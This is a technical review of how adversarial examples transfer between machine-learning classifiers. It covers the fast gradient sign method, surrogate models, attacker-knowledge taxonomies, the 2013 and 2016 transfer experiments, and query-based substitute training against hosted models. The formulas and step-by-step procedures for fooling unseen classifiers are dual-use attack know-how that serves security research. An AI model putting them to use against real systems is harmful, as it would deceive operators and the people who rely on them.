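# How an attacker's knowledge affects the transfer of adversarial examples between machine learning models

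## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and what an attacker can know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see. An image classifier labelled the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon.

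Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning they also fool models other than the one the attacker used to make them. This matters for security because an attacker often cannot look inside the model he wants to fool (the target model). He can instead make adversarial examples on a model he fully controls (a surrogate model) and send them to the target. His chances of success depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and so on what he knows about how the target was built. Much of the research since 2013 bears on how much each piece of that knowledge helps him.

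The field has no agreed definition of "adversarial example". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, writes that he coined the term for images with tiny alterations, but later came to prefer a wider sense that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it does. Including unsuccessful inputs is useful for studying transfer, because an altered image that fools the surrogate but not the target still counts as an adversarial example, and one can ask what share of adversarial examples fail on the target.

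### How a classifier learns, and how to attack it

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the early experiments use MNIST, a public collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image x is a grid of 784 pixels, each a number between 0 (paper) and 1 (ink), and has a correct label y from 0 to 9. A classifier for MNIST is a model that uses a formula to turn the 784 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, and returns the digit with the highest score. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called the weights w.

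Training means finding weights that give a low loss. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and is small when the model gives the correct label high confidence and large when it does not. The training program averages the loss over the labelled examples and computes the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the average would change if each weight were raised slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process.

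An attacker can run the same machinery the other way round. He keeps the weights fixed and asks how the loss on one image would change if each pixel became slightly darker or lighter. That gives 784 slopes, the input gradient, written ∇ₓ loss. Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into the simplest standard attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here δ is the perturbation the attacker adds to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, not its size, so every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, and here it applies to each pixel separately (the "max norm"). Other studies limit the overall Euclidean length of δ, and budgets under the two measures are not directly comparable.

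Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why such a crude step works. If the n weights have average size m, and each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 19.6, although each pixel contributes only 0.025 on average. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues think neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same step to work on them.

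With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear (softmax) classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, a multi-layer neural network of the period, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that people can still read the digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. For the panda, they used an ε of 0.007.

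The iterated version takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and keeps the total change within the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Kurakin and colleagues.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adapts the formula by computing the loss for t instead of the true label and subtracting the step instead of adding it, which moves the image towards t. Goodfellow gives the example of someone trying to get past a face-recognition door, who needs the system to mistake him for a person with access rather than for a random stranger.

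### Attacking a model without seeing it

The gradient in the formula depends on the target model's weights, so an attacker who lacks them cannot compute it. A transfer attack uses another model's gradient instead.

Suppose a bank reads handwritten cheques with a digit classifier that it keeps secret. An attacker trains his own classifier on digit images he has collected and labelled, or on a public set, or he downloads a trained classifier. This classifier is his surrogate, and he has all its weights. He takes the cheque he wants the bank to misread, computes the input gradient on the surrogate, and alters the image with the fast gradient sign step or its iterated version. He checks that the surrogate now gives the wrong digit, then submits the altered cheque to the bank. This is a zero-query attack because he made the example without querying the bank's model.

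A second kind of attacker can send inputs to the target before the attack, record the outputs and train a surrogate on them, called a substitute model. Goodfellow remarks that an attacker who trains on their own data "relies somewhat on luck", whereas one who trains a substitute can raise their success rate by working to copy the target more closely.

The attacker can also choose between stopping at the smallest change that fools the surrogate and using the whole budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, take the second approach, and treat it as widely accepted by then that such high-confidence examples transfer better. The intuition is that the target's boundary between two digits runs near the surrogate's but not in the same place, so an image that has only just crossed the surrogate's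 boundary may well not have crossed the target's.

The attacker therefore has two success rates. The perceived rate is his success on the surrogate, which he can measure. The actual rate is his success on the target, which a zero-query attacker learns only when it is too late to change anything. Suppose he alters 1,000 images and 900 of them fool the surrogate. His perceived success rate is 90%. If 360 of those 900 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 360/900, or 40%. If 10 of the 100 that failed on the surrogate also fool the target, the actual success rate is 370/1,000, or 37%.

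Papers do not always distinguish these. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" in a list of terms as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, and a page later as the ratio Q/P, where P examples fool the surrogate and Q of those also fool the target. In the example above, the first definition gives 37% and the second 40%. The two figures are nearly equal when the attack on the surrogate almost always succeeds, but they can differ greatly when the attack is weak.

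It also matters what counts as fooling. For a targeted attack, Gu and colleagues require both models to output the label the attacker chose, which is harder than getting two models to err. An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives some idea of the gap. They made untargeted examples on a maxout network and passed them to a softmax classifier. Of the examples that fooled the maxout network, 54.6% drew the same wrong digit from the softmax classifier. Of those that fooled both, 84.6% did. Together the two figures imply that about 65% fooled the softmax classifier in one way or another. (Nobody had picked the wrong digit in advance here, so this is agreement between models rather than a targeted attack proper.)

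### The parts an attacker can know

A developer starts with data, decides how to represent it, picks a learning algorithm, runs it, and puts the resulting model where people can use it. Each stage leaves something that an outsider may or may not know:

- The training data, D: the labelled examples themselves. An attacker may have the exact set, other examples of the same kind, or nothing.
- The feature set, X: the numbers that go into the model. For image classifiers these are usually just the pixels, and there is little to hide. A malware detector works on measurements that the developer extracts from a program, and an outsider may not know which ones.
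- The learning algorithm, f: the type of model (a neural network, a decision tree and so on), the loss that training minimises and, for a neural network, the architecture, meaning the number, kind and arrangement of its layers.
- The weights, w, that training produced.
- Answers to queries: what the target returns when the attacker sends it inputs. Goodfellow separates targets that return only a label from those that also return probabilities, since the latter give away more. Attacks that rely on queries alone have become cheap; Vassilev and colleagues put recent ones at typically under 1,000 queries.

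Demontis and colleagues write the first four as a tuple, κ = (D, X, f, w), and treat query access as a separate matter. An attacker with full knowledge has κ = (D, X, f, w) as it stands, and they call this white-box. For a part that the attacker has to approximate, they put a hat on the letter. Their black-box attacker is

κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)

The attacker knows the features but cannot query the target. He has gathered his own data D̂, ideally from the same source as the target's, guessed at a learning algorithm f̂, and trained a surrogate with weights ŵ. The same notation covers intermediate levels of knowledge. An attacker who knows the architecture but has only similar data is (D̂, X, f, ŵ). One who has the data and the complete training recipe is (D, X, f, ŵ). The w still has a hat because neural network training usually starts from random weights, so a second run produces different final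 weights.

Some of the four parts matter less once an attacker has others. To compute an input gradient, an attacker needs the features, the form of the model and the weights w. The calculation doesn't use the training data D, so D doesn't help an attacker who already has w. Without w, D and f help the attacker train a surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's.

White-box attacks serve mostly as a benchmark that developers use to test for the worst case. Demontis and colleagues describe them as giving an empirical upper bound on the damage, but a weak attack can set that bound too low. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on both clean and adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. The network misclassified 17.9% of fast gradient sign examples made on the network itself and 19.6% of those made on a network without the defence. The attacker with less knowledge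 did slightly better, presumably because a single gradient step makes poor use of full knowledge.

### What "black-box" means in different papers

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) and any defences in place. A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" of the system, but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker is anyone between the two. The taxonomy lists common gray-box assumptions: the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, or has the feature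 representation and data distributed like the training data. For finer distinctions, it refers to the FAIL framework by Suciu and colleagues.

The last of those gray-box assumptions is almost exactly what Demontis and colleagues call black-box. Their attacker knows X and ideally has data from the same distribution but, unlike NIST's black-box attacker, cannot query the target model.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define the categories in yet another way. They describe a white-box attacker as having complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, but do not mention training data. A black-box attacker can only observe the target's outputs. Taken literally, these definitions include no term for the zero-query attacker, who observes no outputs.

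| What the attacker has | Demontis and colleagues | NIST taxonomy | Wiyatno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything: (D, X, f, w) | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| The model and its weights, not the training data: (D̂, X, f, w) | no name | gray-box | white-box |
| The architecture and similar data: (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | no name | gray-box | no name |
| The features and similar data, no queries: (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | black-box | gray-box | no name |
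| Queries and nothing else | no name | black-box | black-box |

The table applies each definition literally, though the people who wrote them may well have meant them more loosely. Still, two papers can both report a "black-box" success rate when one attacker trained on data like the target's and the other had only the target's answers. Goodfellow complained about this in 2018 and asked that every paper on black-box attacks specify the access it allows. In all these usages the attacker lacks the target's weights, but each paper has to state what else the attacker does or doesn't have.

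### The first experiments, in 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example", and Vassilev and colleagues trace them back to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to construct attacks. Biggio and colleagues, who published first, studied classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, including support vector machines and small neural networks. They already distinguished an attacker with perfect knowledge of the target from one with limited knowledge.

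In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest perturbation to an image, in Euclidean length, that would make a network output a label they chose. They could always find one. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too, although the researchers had expected the exact perturbation to be an accident of one training run.

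In a first experiment with several MNIST models, transfer was asymmetric. Examples made on a small neural network produced an error rate of 28.9% on a linear classifier, while examples made on that classifier, with perturbations of nearly the same size, produced an error rate of 2% on the network.

A second experiment by Szegedy and colleagues bore more directly on what an attacker knows. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half. They trained a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first network, on the second half. Each misclassified about 2% of clean test images. For each network, they altered the test images until it misclassified all of them, which took an average change of about 0.06 per pixel, and then tested the altered images on the other two networks. They repeated the test with the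 same perturbations scaled up to 0.1.

| Surrogate and target share | Error on target, change of about 0.06 | Error on target, change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, not layer sizes | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| Layer sizes, not training data | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Neither | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |

Each cell gives the results for transfer in both directions between the two networks. Random noise of either size left the error below 3%, so even the weakest of these results is real transfer.

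With the larger perturbation, an attacker who had the right training images but the wrong layer sizes would have fooled the target nearly every time. An attacker who had the right layer sizes but the wrong images would have succeeded less than half the time. Knowing the layer sizes had no visible benefit, since pairs of models that shared them did about as well on average as pairs that shared nothing. With the smaller perturbation, sharing training data helped in only one direction of transfer. The size of the perturbation mattered as much as anything the attacker knew, which is a reason to distrust transfer rates reported without it.

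These were three small networks of one type on one easy dataset, so the results are only weak evidence that data matters more than architecture. The networks also differed only in the sizes of their layers, while an attacker's model may differ much more from the target. For example, the attacker may have a neural network when the target is a decision tree. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow first measured transfer between such different types of model systematically in 2016.

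## The 2016 study: transfer within and between learning algorithms

Most early transfer experiments used a neural network as the surrogate, the target or both. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested five common learning algorithms against one another on digit recognition. Some of these algorithms share little beyond that task. If examples made on a model trained with one algorithm also fooled models trained with the others, an attacker would not need to know which algorithm the target used.

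They tested two hypotheses. The first, which involves no queries to a target, is that transfer within one learning algorithm and transfer between different ones are both "consistently strong phenomena" across machine learning. The second is that practical black-box attacks are possible against any unknown classifier. They tested the second by training substitutes on a target's outputs and attacking classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

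Within-technique transfer, which Papernot and colleagues call intra-technique, occurs between models that use the same learning algorithm but differ in their training data or starting weights. Cross-technique transfer occurs between models that use different algorithms, such as a neural network and a decision tree.

### What the study counted

For a surrogate f, a target f′ and a set of test images X, Papernot and colleagues define the measure

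Ω_X(f, f′) = |{x ∈ X : f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δₓ)}|

where δₓ is the perturbation that the attacker computed for image x on the surrogate. The vertical bars mean "the number of", so Ω is the number of images that get a different label from the target once the attacker has added the perturbation. The correct label does not appear in the formula, and neither does the surrogate's answer to the altered image. On paper, δₓ is the smallest perturbation that changes the surrogate's label, but none of the attacks in the study searches for the smallest one.

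The reported percentages instead measure the share of altered images that the target misclassifies. Suppose the target reads a clean 4 as a 9, and still reads it as a 9 after the attack. Ω excludes this image because the perturbation did not change the prediction, but the image still counts toward the misclassification rate. The difference is small for an accurate target and grows with the target's error rate on clean images. A logistic regression model that Amazon's service trained on MNIST for the later part of the study classified 92.17% of clean test images correctly, so it would show a misclassification rate of 7.83% with no attack. Errors on clean images at that rate cannot explain the highest rates in the study, but they may fully account for some of the lowest.

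### Five kinds of model and how to attack each

Papernot and colleagues chose MNIST because all five algorithms do reasonably well on it. They could apply the fast gradient sign method unchanged to only two of the algorithms, so they adapted it for a third and devised new attacks for the other two.

The deep network had four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers of 100 units each and a final layer producing ten probabilities. The attacker took one fast gradient sign step. The gradient describes the network only near the original image, so a step of any size only approximates the most damaging perturbation.

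Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and converts the ten sums into probabilities. The same one-step attack works on this model and, according to Papernot and colleagues, finds the most damaging perturbation within the per-pixel budget rather than an approximation to it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier does no training in the usual sense. It stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the stored image closest to it. The attacker has no useful gradient, because a small change to the image usually leaves the label exactly as it was, and then at some point the label jumps. Papernot and colleagues got round this by attacking a smoothed version in which every stored image votes on the label:

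f(x) = Σ_z e^(−‖z − x‖²) · Y_z / Σ_z e^(−‖z − x‖²)

Here z runs over the stored images, Y_z is the label of z, and ‖z − x‖ is the Euclidean distance between z and the new image x. Close images carry far more weight than distant ones, so the result resembles the original classifier. But it changes gradually as x changes, so the attacker can take a fast gradient sign step on it. The attacker is therefore using a stand-in built from the target's own data even before transferring examples to another model.

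The support vector machine (SVM) in the study was a set of ten linear classifiers. Each separates one digit from the other nine with a flat boundary, which training places so as to leave the widest possible margin between the two groups. The digit whose classifier gives the strongest score wins. To attack an image of digit k, Papernot and colleagues move it directly against the weights w[k] of that digit's classifier:

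x* = x − ε · w[k] / ‖w[k]‖

Dividing by the length of w[k] gives the step a Euclidean length of exactly ε. The step is perpendicular to the boundary, which is the shortest way out of the region for digit k. It lowers the score for the right digit without aiming at any particular wrong one. The attacker can find the step with a single calculation, whereas the earlier method by Biggio and colleagues required a search.

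A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of whether one pixel is above some threshold. Each series of results ends at a leaf, which carries a label. Papernot and colleagues knew of no earlier published attack on trees. Theirs starts at the leaf that the image reaches and goes up to the nearest fork. The attacker looks down the other branch for a leaf with a different label, and if he finds none, he goes up another level and tries again. He then changes the pixels tested on the way to the leaf he found, so that the image takes that path.

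Suppose the last test the tree applies to an image of a 3 is whether pixel 412 is above 0.2, and that it classifies the image as an 8 if so and as a 3 if not. If the pixel's value is 0.1, raising it to just over 0.2 changes the classification from 3 to 8. The attack isn't designed to keep the total change small, but in practice it altered only a tiny fraction of the pixels.

### Transfer within one learning algorithm

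For the first test, Papernot and colleagues split 50,000 training images into five non-overlapping subsets of 10,000 and trained each of the five algorithms on each subset. They used each of the 25 resulting models to alter the 10,000 test images, which no model had seen in training. Where an attack could be adjusted, they adjusted it until nearly all the altered images fooled the model used to make them (a perceived success rate close to 100%). They then tested the altered images on the other four models trained with the same algorithm.

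In the earlier notation, this attacker is (D̂, X, f, ŵ). He knows the target's algorithm, architecture and settings, but has only data similar to the target's.

Adversarial examples transferred best between logistic regression models, at rates above 94% for every pair. Rates between deep networks were at least 49%. Examples transferred less well between two SVMs, two decision trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers, though Papernot and colleagues describe those rates as non-negligible. For at least one pair of deep networks, about half of the examples failed to transfer even though the attacker knew everything about the target except its weights and exact training images. Szegedy and colleagues had found somewhat lower error rates for two networks in a similar setting, with smaller perturbations.

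Papernot and colleagues conclude that differentiable models, which have usable gradients, are more vulnerable to within-technique transfer than other models. They suggest that the SVM's wide margins protect it, and that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers may be robust because they have no gradients.

The explanation fits the SVM badly. The study lists the SVM as neither differentiable nor linear, but each of its ten scores is a weighted sum of pixels, as in logistic regression, and the weights are its gradient. The study's own attack follows that gradient. Linearity doesn't account for the results either, because the SVM also draws linear boundaries and did not transfer nearly as well as logistic regression. A class at Northeastern University nonetheless concluded that logistic regression transfers so readily because it is linear and comes out much the same every time it is trained,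 according to the student notes *CY 7790, Lecture 6* (Topcuoglu and Lunsford, 2021).

There is a simpler candidate, which is that the perturbations differed in size.

| Model the attacker works on | Attack | Size in the within-technique test | Size in the cross-technique test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | fast gradient sign | 0.3 per pixel | 0.25 per pixel |
| Logistic regression | fast gradient sign | 0.3 per pixel | 0.25 per pixel |
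| Nearest neighbour | fast gradient sign, on the smoothed version | 0.3 per pixel | 0.25 per pixel |
| SVM | step against the weights | Euclidean length 1.5 | Euclidean length 5 |
| Decision tree | change the pixels on the path to another leaf | not adjustable | not adjustable |

The two kinds of ε in the table are in different units, but the cross-technique test can be used to convert between them. In that test, Papernot and colleagues chose settings that would give perturbations of similar total size, and found that an SVM step of 5 matched a per-pixel step of 0.25. At that rate, a per-pixel step of 0.3 corresponds to an SVM step of about 6. In the within-technique test they used an SVM step of 1.5, so the SVM perturbations were about a quarter the size of those for logistic regression. They chose 1.5 because it was enough to fool the surrogate. But examples that only just fool the surrogate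 tend to transfer poorly, and larger perturbations had sharply raised the error rates in the 2013 experiments. The SVM's apparent robustness may come from its margins, from the smaller perturbations or from both, and we can't tell which from this test.

The low transfer between decision trees may likewise be due to the attack as much as to the trees. The attack changes only the pixels that one tree tests, by whatever amount is needed to cross its thresholds. A second tree, trained on other images, may test different pixels.

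Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, argue more generally that earlier work, including the 2016 study, looked for the causes of transfer in the models and left out the properties of the attacks. Their experiments keep to three image networks and vary the attack, using seventeen methods that range from gradient steps to blurring and rotation. In the 2016 study, the attack changed whenever the surrogate was of a type that did not allow gradient steps, so the effects of the attack and the surrogate type are hard to separate.

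### Transfer between learning algorithms

For the second test, Papernot and colleagues trained one model per algorithm, this time on all 50,000 training images. They added a sixth target, an ensemble that returns the most common answer from the five models, or the lowest digit they gave if all five disagree. They had no attack designed for ensembles, so they used this one only as a target.

The 2016 study set its attacks to produce perturbations of similar total size, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The perturbations averaged 11.5% for the gradient-based attacks and the SVM attack. The tree attack couldn't be adjusted, and its perturbations averaged 1.05%, about an eleventh as much.

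Logistic regression was an excellent surrogate for some targets. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The ensemble misclassified 44.14%, its highest rate for any surrogate. Papernot and colleagues note that examples made on logistic regression did better than those made on the deep network against every target except the deep network itself. They also describe the SVM as a strong source of transferable examples. On this evidence, an attacker who wanted one surrogate for many unknown targets would have done better with logistic regression, the simplest model in the study, than with the deep network, the most sophisticated.

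The results varied widely by target model. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate. The nearest-neighbour classifier also held up well. Papernot and colleagues call the decision tree the most vulnerable model, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%. But the SVM had an error rate of 91.43% on logistic regression examples, so the tree can only be the most vulnerable overall, not in the worst case.

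Transfer was strongly asymmetric between some pairs. The SVM misclassified more than 90% of the examples made on logistic regression, while the deep network misclassified at most 38.27% of the same images. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale in 2013. An attacker using logistic regression against the bank's secret digit classifier would very likely succeed if the bank ran an SVM, but would be much less likely to if it ran a deep network.

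The range for the deep network may include direct attacks as well as transfer. Papernot and colleagues' matrix includes the deep network's examples tested on the deep network itself, but they don't specify whether the ranges do too. If 38.27% is the rate for examples made on the same network, transfer from the other four models was weaker than the range suggests. The attack itself would also have been weak, since an attacker with all the weights failed more than 60% of the time. That would be odd, because in the within-technique test a slightly larger step of 0.3 fooled the networks almost every time, although they had been trained on a fifth of the data. The same attack with the same step of 0.25 had also done far better on Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network. A weak attack on the surrogate would also mean that the reported rates understate the transfer rate in the strict sense, which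 counts only examples that fool the surrogate.

The lowest rate, 0.82%, amounts to 82 images in 10,000. Good networks of the time also misclassified some clean digits (about 2% for those of Szegedy and colleagues), so this rate may not reflect any transfer. It most likely comes from examples made on the decision tree, because their perturbations were so small.

The ensemble's results are less bad than they look. Papernot and colleagues write that it is not resilient, most likely because each of its members is vulnerable. But at least 78.85% of the logistic regression examples fooled both the SVM and the tree (91.43 + 87.42 − 100), and the ensemble got only 44.14% wrong. So on at least a third of the images, the SVM and the tree, two of the five voters, were both wrong and the ensemble was still right. Untargeted examples push different models towards different wrong digits, which splits the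 wrong votes, while the models that aren't fooled all vote for the right one. The ensemble's worst error rate is also only about six points above the deep network's, yet the study counts the deep network as resilient.

Decision trees were among the more robust models in the within-technique test but the most vulnerable in the cross-technique test. Topcuoglu and Lunsford describe trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers as somewhat resilient to transfer, which holds for trees only in the first test. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, lists trees among the vulnerable models, which holds for the second. Differences in perturbation size explain most of this apparent conflict. The first test used examples made on other trees, with tiny perturbations. The second also used examples in which nearly any pixel might have shifted by 0.25, enough to change the result of many of the single-pixel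 comparisons that trees use.

### How much of the conclusion holds

The most important limit of the cross-technique test is that the attacker had the target's complete training set, because all five models learned from the same 50,000 images. The attacker didn't know the target's algorithm, so the attacker's knowledge was (D, X, f̂, ŵ). Papernot and colleagues conclude that cross-technique transfer "greatly reduces the minimum knowledge" an attacker needs, but the test supports this only for knowledge of the algorithm, and only when the attacker has the data. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?* (2021) raises the same objection to transfer research in general. Researchers usually test transfer between models trained on the same benchmark dataset, which has probably led them to overestimate how well attacks would work on a real target whose data the attacker lacks.

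Neither test covers an attacker who lacks both the algorithm and the data. Subtracting the cross-technique rates from the within-technique rates does not show how much knowing the algorithm helps an attacker, because the tests also differed in training data, number of training images and perturbation size.

The study also lacks the random-noise control that Szegedy and colleagues had included. This hardly matters for the SVM, because its scores are sums over all the pixels, in which random changes mostly cancel. Its error rate of 91.43% is therefore good evidence that the direction of the perturbation carried over from logistic regression. A decision tree doesn't sum over pixels, so one altered pixel can send an image down the wrong branch regardless of how the others changed. Random changes of 0.25 to every pixel might well cause many errors. Some of the tree's 87.42% error rate could reflect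 its sensitivity to any change of that size, and the study gives no way to estimate how much.

The perturbations were also large. A change of 0.25 or 0.3 per pixel leaves MNIST digits readable but would be obvious on a photograph. Topcuoglu and Lunsford note that MNIST is an easy dataset and that the results need checking on others. Neither test systematically varied the perturbation size for a given pair of models, so the tests don't show how quickly the rates would fall with smaller perturbations.

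A large perturbation budget tends to raise transfer rates, while a weak attack tends to lower them. All the attacks except the one on trees took a single step, and a more careful attacker might have done better against the deep network with the same budget. The low rates for that target are therefore not evidence that deep networks resist transfer in general. The cross-technique test also used only one model of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the rates would change with a different deep network or a tree of a different depth.

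Other studies of transfer attacks, including later ones, also lack fair comparisons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that evaluations of these attacks commonly lacked systematic one-to-one comparison and fair settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reported that there was still no standard framework or criteria for evaluating them.

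Even with these limits, the study shows that adversarial examples can transfer between models made by different learning algorithms. The transfer rate for logistic regression and the SVM is too high to be explained by errors on clean inputs or random noise. That result alone shows that a developer can't rely on an attacker having picked the wrong algorithm. However, both of those models draw linear boundaries, and the least similar pairs, such as logistic regression and the deep network, had much lower transfer rates.

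The results do not support the stronger claim that transfer is consistently strong across machine learning. Papernot and colleagues call cross-technique transfer "a strong but heterogeneous phenomenon", and the evidence supports "heterogeneous" better than "strong", since one target's error rate ranged from under 1% to 38% depending on the surrogate. The evidence for ranking algorithms by vulnerability is even weaker. Decision trees ranked differently in the two tests, and the SVM did well in the first test against perturbations about a quarter the size of those used against logistic regression.

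## Learning a substitute from the target's own answers

In both of the 2016 transfer tests, the attacker had thousands of correctly labelled images like those the target had learned from. A real attacker may have only a few images, but if he can query the target, he can train a substitute model on its answers instead. Earlier that year, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) had shown how to do this with a manageable number of queries.

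Their attacker sees only the label that the target gives each input, not the probabilities. He does not know the target's architecture, weights or training data. He knows roughly what its inputs and outputs are, for example that it takes images of digits and returns a number from 0 to 9.

### The training loop

An attacker with unlimited queries could copy the target by sending it every possible input, but even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise as queries, and their substitutes failed to learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. They therefore start with a few realistic images and generate variations on them:

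1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. A convolutional network is an obvious choice for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record the labels.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

Step 5 uses the substitute's Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the effect of each pixel on each of the ten outputs. For an image x that the target has labelled Õ(x), the attacker takes the slopes for that label, keeps only their signs, and moves every pixel by a small amount λ:

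x_new = x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)])

F is the substitute, and λ is 0.1 in most of the experiments. The calculation resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it produces a training example, not yet an attack. Papernot and colleagues reason that the substitute needs the most examples along the directions in which its output changes fastest. As written, the formula raises the substitute's score for the label the target has just given. If the target then gives the new image a different label, the substitute was wrong about that region, and the next round of training can correct it.

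The set doubles in each round and each image requires one query, so ρ rounds starting from n seeds take n·2^ρ queries in total. With 100 seeds, three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400.

### The first test on a hosted model

Papernot and colleagues tested their attack on a model they could not inspect, using MetaMind, an online service that trained and hosted neural networks. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and 36 hours later had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy that returned only labels. They trained two substitutes for six rounds each, then used each one to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images with a single gradient step of ε = 0.3.

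| Seed images | Substitute's accuracy on clean digits | Altered images that MetaMind's model misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from the MNIST test set | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The trackpad digits show that the attacker doesn't need seeds from the target's own dataset, although the images he altered to attack the target still came from MNIST. Even when the substitute misclassified a third of clean digits, adversarial examples made with it fooled the target nearly four times in five.

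The same thing happened with a traffic-sign classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves. A substitute trained from 500 seeds was less accurate than two trained from 1,000 (60.12% against 71.42%), but its adversarial examples transferred about as well or better. They conclude that a substitute's accuracy and its usefulness to an attacker are not strongly correlated. Three substitutes with different architectures are weak evidence for this, but the MetaMind results also support it.

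The success rates depended heavily on the target and the perturbation budget. Against a digit classifier trained locally, adversarial examples from a substitute with the target's architecture succeeded 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25, 75.74% at 0.4 and 85.22% at 0.5. (A change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.) Eight substitutes with other architectures all did worse than the matching one at ε = 0.4, with success rates between 43.48% and 65.95%, though Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited.

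### Making fewer queries

Doubling the set each round soon requires many queries, which a service may charge for or notice as unusual. Papernot and colleagues made two changes to the loop in the later transfer study.

The first is a periodic step size, in which the attacker reverses the sign of λ every τ rounds. With τ = 3, the attacker makes new images by adding the step in rounds 0 to 2 and subtracting it in rounds 3 to 5. Reversing the direction helps, possibly because repeated steps in one direction tend to push pixels out of the allowed range from 0 to 1, where the program has to clip them.

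The second change is reservoir sampling, a method of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The attacker lets the set double for the first σ rounds. After that he draws only κ images per round to make new ones from, so each later round costs κ queries. The total is

n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ)

With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 800 + 400·3 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. Ten rounds take 3,600 instead of 102,400.

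To find out which kinds of model can be copied this way, Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for all five types of classifier from the transfer tests. They counted how often each substitute and its target gave the same label to clean MNIST test images.

| Substitute | Deep network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, original loop | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
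| with periodic step | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| with periodic step and sampling | 82.90% | 83.33% | 77.22% | 48.62% | 82.46% |
| Logistic regression, original loop | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
| with periodic step | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |
| with periodic step and sampling | 67.85% | 78.94% | 79.20% | 41.93% | 70.92% |

The periodic step helped against every target except the tree. Adding sampling then reduced the gain, and deep-network substitutes copying an SVM or a tree did worse than with the original loop.

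Decision trees were by far the hardest to copy. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is because trees have no gradients, but nearest-neighbour classifiers have none either, and the deep network copied those well. A target that is hard to copy may still be vulnerable, because the match rates were measured on clean images, and the MetaMind test had already shown that a substitute can disagree with the target on many clean images and still be useful for attacking it.

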